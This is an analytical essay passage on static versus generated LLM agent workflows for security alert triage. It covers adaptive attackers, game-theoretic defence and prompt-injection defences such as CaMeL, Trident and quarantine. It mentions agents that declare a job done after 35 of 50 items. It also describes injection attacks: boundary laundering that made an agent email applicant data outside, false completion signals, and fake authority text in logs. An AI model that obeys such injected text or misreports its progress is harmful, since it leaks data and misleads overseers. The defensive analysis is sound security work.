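Yue and colleagues call for tests with failing tools, noisy search results and changed interfaces, and say controlled tests of this kind are rare. They add that very few papers report the cost of recovering after a change. For alert triage, a fair test would give an editing workflow and a static pipeline with sensible retries the same tools and token budget, move the logs partway through some runs, and measure accuracy and cost.

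### Claude Code's dynamic workflows

Anthropic released dynamic workflows in Claude Code in late May 2026, which brought workflow generation to an ordinary product. Claude writes a JavaScript script for each task. `agent()` starts one agent, `parallel()` runs several at once and waits for all of them, and `pipeline()` processes each item in a list. Once the user approves the script, a separate runtime executes it. Results pass between agents as variables in the script, so only the final answer enters the main conversation.

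Claude can adapt the structure before the run, but it is largely fixed once the run starts. The script can include branches and loops, such as a loop that keeps starting agents until they find nothing new, but Claude has to write these beforehand. According to Anthropic, the runtime blocks random numbers and clock readings inside the script so that a restarted run repeats the same calls. If the user edits the script and restarts it, agents before the first change return their saved results, and later ones run again.

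For the mailbox alert, Claude could write a script that reads the forwarding rule, checks logins and looks for the same rule elsewhere. If the login to web-04 turned up halfway through, the script would probably have no stage for it, but Claude could write a second script after reading the first one's result. Anthropic describes a similar process under a setting called ultracode, where Claude may use one workflow to understand some code, another to change it and a third to check the change. The security team could also save the first script as a command and reuse it for later mailbox alerts.

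Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) argues that static workflows tend to be generic because they have to work for every edge case, whereas Claude can now write a dynamic workflow to fit the task. The article also lists problems with a single agent that works for a long time in one context. The agent may stop after 35 of 50 items and declare the job done, favour its own findings when asked to judge them, or lose track of a constraint as software repeatedly shortens its history. These are good reasons to divide work among agents with fresh contexts, but static workflows do that too. Only the argument about generic designs favours dynamic workflows, and the article supports it with examples, not measurements.

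The largest example is the conversion of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a series of workflows that produced about 750,000 lines of code in eleven days, with hundreds of agents and two reviewers for each file. The new version passed 99.8% of the existing tests but was not yet in production at the time of the announcement. This shows that generated workflows can handle very large jobs. But the job consisted of repeating similar steps on many files, so an engineer might have written a pipeline for it, and the example doesn't show that generated workflows are better than such a pipeline.

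Anthropic warns in both articles that dynamic workflows can use substantially more tokens than an ordinary session, and it recommends starting with a limited task to see how much. It also suggests asking whether a job needs more computation, since most ordinary programming doesn't need five reviewers. Users can set a token limit in the prompt.

### The price of flexibility

Planning uses tokens even when it produces the usual plan. The three model calls for web-03 used 12,000 tokens. A planner that needed another 3,000 to read the alert and a list of available stages would increase the total by a quarter. Planning before each of the four stages would double it. For 10,000 alerts a day, a single 3,000-token planning prompt per alert would cost about $240 in input tokens with Claude Fable 5.2. That may be worth paying for unfamiliar alerts, but most of the money would go on alerts that the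 existing template already handles.

Testing also gets harder, because a planner can leave out the validation stage, which a static template always includes. Even if the planner includes validation for all 300 test alerts, the true omission rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 100 alerts a day. Code could reject any plan without a validation stage, but somebody has to think of each such rule, which brings back some of the work of designing a template. Yue and colleagues likewise write that restrictions make a workflow easier to check but may exclude the solutions that made flexibility attractive. They also list safeguards that a flexible workflow needs, including limits on tokens and edits, rules for stopping, and a fallback for when a tool fails.

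A planner may also produce different plans for alerts that mean the same thing. If one detector reports "mailbox forwards to external address" and another reports "external auto-forward rule found", the planner might include a login check for only the first. RobustFlow (Yue et al.) trains a workflow generator to avoid this. It groups requests that have the same meaning and trains the generator to favor structures that stay stable across the group. It also measures how similar the resulting graphs are, which would be a useful test for any planner. But a consistent planner can still be wrong, since it could leave out the login check every time.

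The last difficulty is credit assignment, working out which decision deserves credit or blame for a result. When training DyFlow, Wang and colleagues labelled every plan in a run as good if the run succeeded and bad if it failed. If the executor made a mistake in the last of four rounds, three sound plans would be labelled bad. Wang and colleagues chose this method because scoring each plan separately was unreliable, as a good plan can fail when the executor makes a mistake.

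Developers comparing systems face the same problem, because a higher score could come from a new connection, an extra check, a different prompt or more computation. A static pipeline at least lets a team test one stage alone on saved evidence. In a workflow that is edited as it runs, a different validation result may lead the designer to plan different later stages, so runs with the old and new prompts soon have little in common.

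### When a static template is enough

Yue and colleagues conclude that a static template is often sufficient if three conditions hold together:

- The possible operations are limited enough for a designer or program to search through the combinations.
- The test used to compare designs reliably separates good ones from bad ones.
- The work repeats often enough to justify the effort of improving a template.

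They present these as patterns across the literature rather than fixed rules. The conditions often occur together when tools are stable and checks are strong, as in programming tasks with good tests. A well-chosen template can then do better than a plan written for each case, and it is cheaper and easier to debug.

Alert triage only partly meets the conditions. Scans of WordPress sites are repetitive, and only a few searches are useful. But old alerts make an unreliable test, because they contain few real break-ins and analysts may have closed some of those by mistake. A team would need the same test to judge a planner, so this is not a strong reason to prefer a dynamic workflow.

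Yue and colleagues recommend using the least flexibility the work requires. Selection is enough if cases differ mainly in difficulty. Generation makes sense if they need different steps, and editing if a run uncovers facts that no plan could have included. A security team could therefore keep the four stages for web alerts, generate a workflow for alerts that match no existing branch, and allow editing only in investigations where one finding often leads to another server or account. If mailbox alerts repeatedly produce the same workflow, the team can test it and add it to the template as a new branch.

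## Opponents who adapt to a fixed procedure

An intruder or fraudster who learns how the pipeline decides can deliberately choose the cases it handles worst. When a database team renames a column, by contrast, the number of alerts affected does not depend on how badly the pipeline handles them.

Adaptive opponents change the earlier calculation, in which a pipeline handled 95% of expected alerts correctly but only 10% of unexpected ones. Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive in a day and five come from real intrusions. If all five intruders switch from an expected method to an unexpected one, the pipeline's overall accuracy falls by only about 0.04 percentage points, but the average number of intrusions it handles correctly falls from 4.75 to 0.5. The team would hardly notice a change in the pipeline's scores, especially since intrusions that nobody detects aren't recorded.

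Opponents can learn a rule without seeing the template. A fraudster who makes payments of different sizes may notice that the bank holds those over $1,000 and lets smaller ones through. But stealing $10,000 in payments below the limit takes at least eleven of them, and each gives the victim or the bank another chance to notice. A fixed, well-known rule can therefore work well if avoiding it means giving up much of what the opponent wants.

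### Two routes and one check

Suppose intruders can reach a company's data by two equally valuable routes, its web servers (A) and its staff mailboxes (B). The pipeline has time to examine only one route per alert. It detects 80% of intrusions on that route and none on the other.

If opponents use route A nine times in ten, a pipeline that always examines A catches 72% of them (0.9 × 0.8). Once they learn the rule, they all use B and the pipeline catches nobody. If code instead flips a fair coin for each alert to choose which route to examine, the pipeline examines the right one half the time and catches 40%, whichever route opponents prefer and even if they know about the coin.

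| Rule | Opponents use A nine times in ten | Opponents know the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always examine A | 72% | 0% |
| Examine A three times in four | 56% | 20% |
| Flip a fair coin | 40% | 40% |

While opponents haven't adapted, the coin's catch rate is 32 percentage points lower than that of always examining A. If some opponents know the rule and the rest still favour A, always examining A catches more than the coin until about 44% of opponents know. No mix of opponents makes the compromise in the middle row better than both of the others, but it limits the damage if the team has misjudged the mix.

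A designer can write random choices into a static template, such as a coin flip or a set probability of sending an alert to a second validator. Predictability is therefore a separate fault from fixed structure, and a designer can correct it without changing the structure.

A dynamic workflow can also be predictable. Suppose a planner finds out after each alert which route the intruder used, and always changes the workflow to examine that route at the next alert. An opponent who works this out can avoid every check by alternating between routes A and B.

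It makes sense for code to make the random choice, since a model asked to "pick a route at random" may follow patterns that an opponent could learn. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) studies strategic games with a similar setup, in which the system generates the random options and the model only decides whether to use them.

### The minimax guarantee and its limits

Let *p* be the chance that the pipeline examines A, and *q* the chance that the opponent uses A. The detection rate is

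*D* = 0.8 × [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

An opponent who knows *p* will use whichever route the pipeline examines less often, which leaves a detection rate of 0.8 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*). The rate is highest, at 40%, when *p* is one half. Game theorists call setting *p* to one half a minimax strategy, because it minimises the most that the opponent can achieve. No other rule can guarantee more, since an opponent who chooses a route by flipping a fair coin holds the detection rate to 40% whatever *p* is.

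The odds should be even only because the routes are equally valuable. Suppose instead that an undetected intrusion costs $3 million on A and $1 million on B. If *p* is the probability of examining A, the expected loss from an attempt, in millions, is 3(1 − 0.8*p*) on A and 1 − 0.8(1 − *p*) on B. These are equal when *p* is 0.875, which gives an expected loss of $0.9 million on either route. The maximum expected loss would be $1 million if A were always examined and $1.8 million if a fair coin decided, so here the fixed rule is better than randomising with even odds.

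The guarantee also assumes that the opponent can't see the result of the flip before choosing a route. If the pipeline picked one route each morning and used it all day, an early probe could reveal which one it was.

Even a sound guarantee of detecting 40% of attempts may give little protection against someone who can keep trying. If detection only blocks the attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 99%. Li and Zhu write that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed continuously. But if the first detection locks the opponent out for good, the chance of getting through five times in a row is under 8%. The company's response to a detection can therefore matter as much as the detection rate.

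The most serious limit is that the designer may not have modelled every action an opponent can take. Suppose intruders can also come in through a supplier's account, which none of the pipeline's searches cover. An opponent who finds this third route escapes detection every time, whatever the odds on A and B. Adding the route to the template and examining all three equally often would again guarantee some chance of detection, but only about 27%, and somebody has to think of the route first. A coin toss between A and B would never reveal it. Analysts could find it by investigating a few randomly chosen alerts without following the template, although this would be slow if the route is rare.

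### One-shot, Stackelberg and repeated games

Li and Zhu match static workflows to one-shot games, sequential workflows to Stackelberg games, and dynamic workflows to repeated or stochastic games. The alert pipeline could face an intruder in any of these games. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) makes the defender the Stackelberg leader, who moves first, expecting the attacker to see the move and choose its best response. In a repeated game, according to *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), players can adjust their next move after seeing the last round's actions and payoffs.

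| Game | Li and Zhu's matching workflow | How the alert pipeline could be in it |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Static | An intruder who knows nothing about the pipeline tries once |
| Stackelberg | Sequential | An intruder learns the rule and then picks a route |
| Repeated or stochastic | Dynamic, closed-loop | The same intruder returns every week, and the team changes the odds in between |

In a stochastic game, the state of the system can change between rounds as well.

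The last column describes the same four stages in every row. The rows differ in how much the intruder knows, how often they come back, and whether the team edits the template. The mapping is therefore a poor guide to the contest between a pipeline and an opponent. Li and Zhu apply it largely to agents inside a workflow, where one agent's output determines what the next one sees. That may help decide which agent gets which information, but the agents in the alert pipeline are all on the same side.

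A static pipeline that has run for months is usually a Stackelberg leader against outsiders, even if its designer never thought of it that way, because the company has committed to a procedure that opponents can study before they act. In the two-route example, this is disastrous if the company always examines A, but harmless if it chooses the route by a fair coin flip, because the opponent gains nothing from knowing the odds.

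Li and Zhu also want designers to aim for an equilibrium, in which neither an agent nor an adversary can do better by changing only its own behaviour. They write that this makes a workflow robust. Like the minimax guarantee, however, this robustness covers only the behaviour included in the model, so it would not cover the supplier's account either.

Their better argument for dynamic workflows comes from repeated play. In malware detection, they write, defenders train a detector, attackers change their software to evade it, and defenders retrain. A workflow that adjusted in time could examine A while opponents still favoured it, catch 72%, and switch to the coin when opponents began to move away from A. A team can also adjust a static template by editing it between runs, but according to Li and Zhu, this works only if threats evolve more slowly than people can respond. The UK's National Cyber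 Security Centre assessed in November 2026 that attackers' AI tools work faster than unaided human attackers and learn instantly from failures, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

Faster changes help only if the defender can tell that opponents have moved. In the two-route example, a pipeline that always examines A detects fewer intrusions when opponents switch to B, which looks the same as a month with fewer attacks. Examining B now and then gives the team evidence of the switch, so some randomness is useful even to a defender who intends to adapt.

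### PenHeal and the question of who leads

Li and Zhu's main example of game-theoretic design is PenHeal, a system that looks for weaknesses in a computer and recommends fixes. *PenHeal* (Huang and Zhu, 2024) describes two modules that run in a fixed order. Quanyan Zhu co-wrote both works.

In the testing module, a planner keeps a list of tasks, and other components carry them out and summarise the results. The planner marks tasks as done or failed and can add new ones. After a success, the program instructs the planner to continue as if the weaknesses found so far didn't exist, so that it looks for others. The remediation module then receives the list of weaknesses. One model proposes fixes and another scores their value, and the user can set the cost of each type of fix. Ordinary code picks the combination with the highest total value within a budget, with at most one fix per weakness.

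Li and Zhu present this as a Stackelberg game in which the remediation agent is the leader and the testing agent the follower. The leader in such a game normally moves first, but here the remediation agent moves second, after seeing the testing agent's results. Later in the chapter, Li and Zhu write that early-stage agents may act as leaders, which would make the testing agent the leader.

Li and Zhu's description could fit a system in which the leader commits to a policy instead of a single action. The remediation agent would announce its budget and priorities before testing starts, and the testing agent could then concentrate on weaknesses that the budget might leave open. PenHeal doesn't work like this. The user gives the testing module little more than the machine's address, and Huang and Zhu's paper contains no Stackelberg model. Li and Zhu also write that remediation changes the future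 attack surface, but PenHeal only recommends fixes and doesn't apply them or test the machine again.

PenHeal is a static workflow by Yue and colleagues' definition, with a flexible agent inside its first stage. The planner can revise its task list, but it can't skip remediation, and the remediation module can't request more tests. PenHeal, which Li and Zhu give as an example of strategic design, is therefore close to the kind of workflow they consider too rigid for cybersecurity.

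PenHeal's results don't require a game-theoretic explanation either. The system found 57% of the ten types of weakness on its test machine, compared with 43% for PentestGPT, an earlier system, and 20% for GPT-4 alone. Li and Zhu credit strategic coordination between the two agents, but coverage fell to 17% when Huang and Zhu removed the instruction to ignore weaknesses already found, and to 23% when they removed the excerpts from reference books that help the system write commands. Both features belong to the testing module and would work without a remediation agent. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a later comparison of such systems, also attributes PenHeal's more stable commands to its retrieved guidance.

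PenHeal's recommended fixes scored 32% higher for effectiveness than PentestGPT's and 46% lower for cost than GPT-4's. But PenHeal had an advantage, because the model that scored every system's fixes was also the one PenHeal used to choose its own. A fair test of strategic coordination would keep both modules and vary only whether the testing agent receives the remediation agent's priorities.

Huang and Zhu ran each system three times on one deliberately vulnerable practice machine. Nobody changed tactics in response to a fix, so the runs did not test the systems against an adaptive opponent.

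### Experiments with adaptive opponents

Li and Zhu's claim that static workflows struggle against adaptive opponents rests mainly on theory. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* notes a shortage of systematic research on game-theoretic language-model agents in this field. Many security tests also can't show adaptation because they replay recorded activity. In Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, agents search a live log system, but the activity in it was recorded earlier, so the attacker can't respond to what an agent finds.

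*Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows how to build an opponent that responds to the defender. A simulated fraudster opens with a message from a reference set. In later rounds, the program writes a new message that takes the defender's last action into account, then checks that the message still pursues the same goal, such as obtaining a payment. Without that check, the fraudster's messages could get past the defender because they had become harmless.

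*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much attackers gain from observation. It set attacking models against defending models in three scenarios and gave each attacker 15 attempts per contest. Some attackers could see their earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the scorer, while others started afresh each time. The attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests, or 11 without two disputed wins, and those without it won none.

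Attackers with and without history had the same number of attempts, so persistence alone can't explain the difference. But attackers who won none of 36 contests could still have a true success rate of up to about 10%. A real intruder gets no feedback from a scorer and often sees only whether an account still works, so the experiment probably exaggerates how quickly an outsider could learn a pipeline's rules. It also didn't compare fixed defences with flexible ones, so a dynamic workflow might have lost just as often.

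*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) comes closest to the alert pipeline. Canale simulated a large technology company with 35 log sources and 26 attack types, and ran a staged pipeline on it. Rules and statistical detectors pick out suspicious events, code combines them into a risk score for each person, device or service, and high-scoring alerts go straight to analysts. Gemini 4 receives only the less certain alerts and may close one only if its confidence is high enough. The order of these steps is fixed, so the workflow is static.

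Over three simulated periods, the pipeline found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. An attacker who adapted to the model's decisions tried to get it to close alerts for seven attacks and failed each time. One reason is that 80% of the attacks the pipeline detected reached analysts whatever the model's decision. To avoid this, an attacker who knew the rule would still have to keep the risk score low, which could mean giving up part of the attack.

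With only seven attempts, the attacker's true success rate could be as high as 35%. The attacker also adapted only by changing text in records the model would read, and didn't switch to a method the pipeline handled badly.

Another of Canale's tests gives some idea of what such a switch could do. In three new simulated periods, the pipeline found 57% of attacks, but only 17% of those of types held out during tuning. No opponent chose those types for being hard to detect, so someone looking for the pipeline's weakest point might evade detection more often. But the held-out types were new to every part of the pipeline, and Canale didn't test whether a workflow that could change its own stages would have found more of them.

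The simulation also favours the defender, because every system keeps logs and the records needed to link them are complete. On one set of real login records, Canale's pipelines only once found the simulated attackers' activity while staying within the limit of ten false alarms a day.

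## Hostile text in the pipeline's inputs

The attacker in Canale's simulation tried to get alerts closed by changing text that the model would read. This is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in a model's input to make the model follow the outsider's instructions. An attacker may want the model to misuse a tool, leak data or give a distorted answer.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and poorly written code pastes it into a query. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. Programmers stopped SQL injection by fixing the structure of the query before inserting the input, so the database treats the input only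 as a value. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper concludes that software outside the model has to enforce the separation.

Alert triage is unusually exposed to this attack. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that intruders choose much of what a security log contains, including the paths they request and the usernames they try. They don't need access to the log system, because the server records their requests. In the web-03 case, someone at the outside address wrote the text of all 40 requests, and the alert may quote some of it.

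### How a handoff makes hostile text look trusted

Suppose the validation agent reads a hostile record and repeats part of it in its note. The summary agent receives the note as output from an earlier stage, with nothing to show that an attacker wrote some of it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this boundary laundering and demonstrates it with three agents that used GPT-5.2. An orchestrator got data on job applicants from a database agent, summarised it, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents kept to their plans because each ran a defence that hid the data from the model doing the planning. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions and also emailed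 the applicants' data to an outside address.

Hostile text can pass through several stages this way. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed arrangement of ten agents, three of which reviewed or validated the others' work. Hostile text in retrieved content passed at least two handoffs unnoticed in 61% to 72% of runs, depending on the model. It typically crossed four to six handoffs, and the pipeline rarely recovered. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent system.

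Another of Bappy and colleagues' tests shows that a fixed arrangement of agents doesn't ensure that they follow the plan. The plan was only text in a model's context, with nothing to enforce it. False signals that the task was already complete made the agents skip more than half of the plan in 81% to 86% of runs. In the alert pipeline, code chooses the next stage, so text claiming that the work is finished can't make the pipeline skip validation.

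### The case for fixed control flow

The argument that a fixed order protects against hostile text goes like this:

1. The designer sets the steps before any model reads untrusted text.
2. Untrusted text can only fill data fields within those steps.
3. Untrusted text therefore can't add, remove or reorder actions.

This holds for the web-03 pipeline as designed. Suppose one of the requests contains text meant to make a model delete the logs, and the validation agent follows it completely. The agent has no tools, and code reads only one field of its output to choose the next stage. Because the evidence can be sent back only once, the attacker can at most choose among three routes, none of which deletes anything: a pass, a pass after a second round of searches, or a summary with a note that the evidence is incomplete.

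The return path needs some care, though, because text from the log can influence the new searches if the query agent reads the validation agent's note before writing them. The code still allows only SELECT statements and 100 rows, so the attacker could waste the second round but couldn't change any data.

The second premise fails if the retrieval stage has broad tools. Suppose the designer replaces the code in stage 2 with an agent that can run any command and open any web page. The four stages still run in the same order, but the agent now chooses actions after reading the results of its earlier actions. Hostile text in a log could lead it to send other logs to an outside site.

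The protection also fails if free text reaches a stage that has authority to act. A fifth agent that reads the summary and can close alerts might close this one because of a sentence that came from a web request. Both pipelines are still static by Yue and colleagues' definition, so a static template alone doesn't guarantee safety, because the protection covers only the actions that code controls.

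### Six patterns for limiting the damage

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to build agents along these lines:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
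|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | A model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | A model lists its actions before reading any data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Distort the value for its own document |
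| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Falsify the values that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | A model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step that came before the removal |

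The alert pipeline is closest to plan-then-execute, except that a designer wrote the plan. Map-reduce would help it less than it helps a shopping assistant, one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples. There, a hostile review can affect only the product it is about. In the alert pipeline, one intruder may have written all 40 requests and could mislead 40 separate readers in the same way.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten example systems and discuss the usefulness each one loses, but they don't measure the loss. For an agent that answers questions from a database, they suggest keeping the query results away from the model. The agent then can't judge whether it has found enough data. The alert pipeline can't adopt this version because its validation stage has to make that judgement. The researchers also doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model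 can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend agents built for one application, which favours narrow pipelines.

### CaMeL

The best-known attempt at a general solution is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns with labels on data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees untrusted data.
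2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text, such as an email address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. These labels are called capabilities.
4. Before each tool call, a rule checks the labels on the inputs and allows or denies the call.

The rules matter because a correct plan can still use a false value. Suppose the program looks up Bob's address in some chat messages and then sends him the time of a meeting. A hostile message can't add a step, but it might make the quarantined model return someone else's address. A rule can block any recipient that came from an untrusted source, but it would also block Bob's real address if that came from the same messages.

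CaMeL's main guarantee is that only trusted input determines which steps the program contains. Untrusted data can select an existing branch but can't create a new one, however badly it misleads the quarantined model. CaMeL's trust labels are less reliable because, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out, the interpreter can miss an influence when the program doesn't take a branch. If a program changes a value only when an email contains a certain word, a value left unchanged also depends on the email, but CaMeL may still label it as trusted.

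Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack of the kind it is designed to stop succeeded. *Trident* (2026) later found a much larger gap in task completion. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 46.4% of AgentDojo's tasks and an undefended agent completed 86.6%. How much CaMeL reduces task completion evidently depends a good deal on the model and the set-up.

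CaMeL writes a new program for each request, so it isn't a static workflow. Its security comes from fixing the steps before any untrusted text arrives, which a template written months earlier also does. For alerts, however, a static template has an advantage, because its designer wrote it before the alert existed. CaMeL's planner would take the alert as its request, and the alert may quote the intruder, so the planner would have to work only from trusted fields, such as the name of the detection rule and the server.

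Steps that are fixed in advance are also easier to check. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts CaMeL's program into a graph. It then uses a model checker, software that examines every possible path, to test the graph against rules about the order of steps. In security work, for example, the agent must confirm which machine is affected before isolating it, and every ticket must end in resolution or escalation. The researchers wrote a safe plan for handling an alert and seven unsafe variants of it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the gap is unsurprising, but CaMeLoT does complete its check before any tool runs. A team with a static template would need to repeat the check only after editing the template.

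### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL to counter boundary laundering. It splits every handoff into two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planner can use by name but can't read. The interpreter is meant to block any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the job applicant example, the notification agent's planner would see an instruction to send the attached summary, but not the summary's text.

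They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models and 949 attacked runs for each model and design. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Design | Average of five models | GPT-4.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | 36.1% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. Narisetty and colleagues warn against relying on tests with fixed attacks. They cite a study of twelve earlier defences that worked on the model or its input. Most of these were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Defences that use code to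 check actions should be harder to beat, but nobody has tested them as thoroughly.

On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agents had committed to a plan before seeing the data, the same weakness Li and Zhu see in static workflows.

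The alert pipeline could also use separate channels, but they would protect it less. Its validation and summary agents have to read the evidence to do their jobs, whereas a planner can send a summary without reading it.

### Quarantine for agents that read untrusted text

Anthropic recommends a simpler rule, which it calls quarantine, for workflows that triage support requests or bug reports, including workflows that Claude writes itself. Agents that read untrusted public content may not take high-privilege actions. Other agents take those actions, using the information that the first agents pass on. Anthropic gives no measurements of how well this works.

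If the alert pipeline had a fifth agent that could block addresses, quarantine would keep that agent away from the logs, but it doesn't specify how the agents that read the logs should pass on information. If the summary agent passes on free text, an intruder's words can still reach the blocking agent through boundary laundering. It would be safer to pass on one address, which code has compared with the alert, and one value from a short list such as "block" or "ask a human". Hostile text could still cause the wrong choice, so it makes sense to leave closing alerts to the analyst.

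### When the next step depends on untrusted text

Some tasks can't be planned before an agent reads the data. *Trident* gives the example of a user asking an agent to do whatever a caterer's email requests. These tasks are a minority in existing tests, making up 20 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo and 15 of the 56 in *SPIDES* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents. Alert triage also includes such tasks, for instance when a log shows that the intruder moved on to web-04.

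Trident is a design for these tasks that lets an agent revise its plan after reading. A planning model never sees untrusted text, a second model reads the text but has no permissions, and a third writes the security rules from the user's request. The planner can ask the reading model questions with a limited set of answers, and code counts how much information comes back. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among eight options counts as three. If the answers use at most β bits, and signals such as failed queries use at most σ, the attacker can choose among at most

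2^(β + σ)

different courses of action. This bound is a theorem, with a computer-checked proof, but it can be very loose. A run that used 19 bits for answers and 5 for signals, at the low end of the medians in the tests, would leave up to about 17 million possibilities. The tests also put no cap on either number, so Trident's results there came from hiding the text, checking each action against the rules and asking the user for approval.

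The tests used 45 new tasks, of which 43 left part of the plan to untrusted content. FIDES is another design that labels data, but it plans one step at a time. All the figures are for runs under attack, and for the last two designs they assume a careless user who approves every request:

| Design | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded, Sonnet 4.5 |
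|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0% |
| FIDES with user approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

Every attack on the last two designs would have failed if the user had rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Real users will reject some of these requests and approve others.

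CaMeL was very secure here but almost useless, and its fixed plan was only part of the reason. In 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, its rules blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377 runs, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. Trident did better but cost about $0.10 per run with GPT-4.1, versus about $0.01 for the undefended agent. Under attack, it completed only 22% to 41% of the 18 tasks in which the choice of actions depended on the content.

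A static template can borrow the idea of limited answers. The alert pipeline could include a stage where a model names one more server to examine. Code would check that the name is in the company's inventory and then run the same four searches there. With 256 servers, the answer would carry eight bits, and hostile text could at worst waste a round of searches on the wrong machine. The designer would have to anticipate the need to examine another server, but not which one.

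### False evidence that changes no step

An intruder who wants an alert closed needs only a false "pass" or a reassuring summary. The pipeline can produce either without taking a forbidden action or departing from its fixed order, so fixed control flow gives little protection against the attack that matters most in alert triage.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. With five attempts per task, this design retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It was also vulnerable to branch steering, the paper's term for attacks that make an agent follow a branch already in its plan. The plans usually included a branch for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could send the agent to an attacker's website. Having a second model check the screen didn't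 reliably stop such attacks.

Pandey and Bhujang tested the effect of hostile text in security logs. They had GPT-4o mini label, summarise or recommend a response to invented log entries, including 120 malicious ones that contained hostile text. The model had no tools, so the text could affect only its answer. Plain commands to ignore the instructions never got a malicious entry labelled as harmless. False claims of authority did so for 68% of entries under a simple prompt. That fell to 15% when the prompt marked log fields as untrusted data, but was 33% when the researchers also restricted the output to a few fixed labels. Restricting the output this way doesn't stop hostile text from influencing which label the model picks.

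Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the structure of the log or an earlier verdict succeeded 96% of the time under the simple prompt and 38% when the model had to use a fixed template. Under the simple prompt, most corrupted summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Few explicitly labelled the entry benign, so a gate that checked only for that label would have missed nearly all the corrupted summaries.

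GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may resist hostile text much better, as Gemini 4 did in Canale's small test. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the specific fields behind any verdict of "harmless" and never recommend inaction without evidence that software can check.

For web-03, code could insert the number of failed requests, the logins, the new files and the plugin version into the summary. Text in a web request couldn't change those details, although an incorrect inventory could still make them wrong. The model would write only the part that needs judgement, such as what the requests were probably for, and the analyst should read that part knowing that the intruder may have influenced it.
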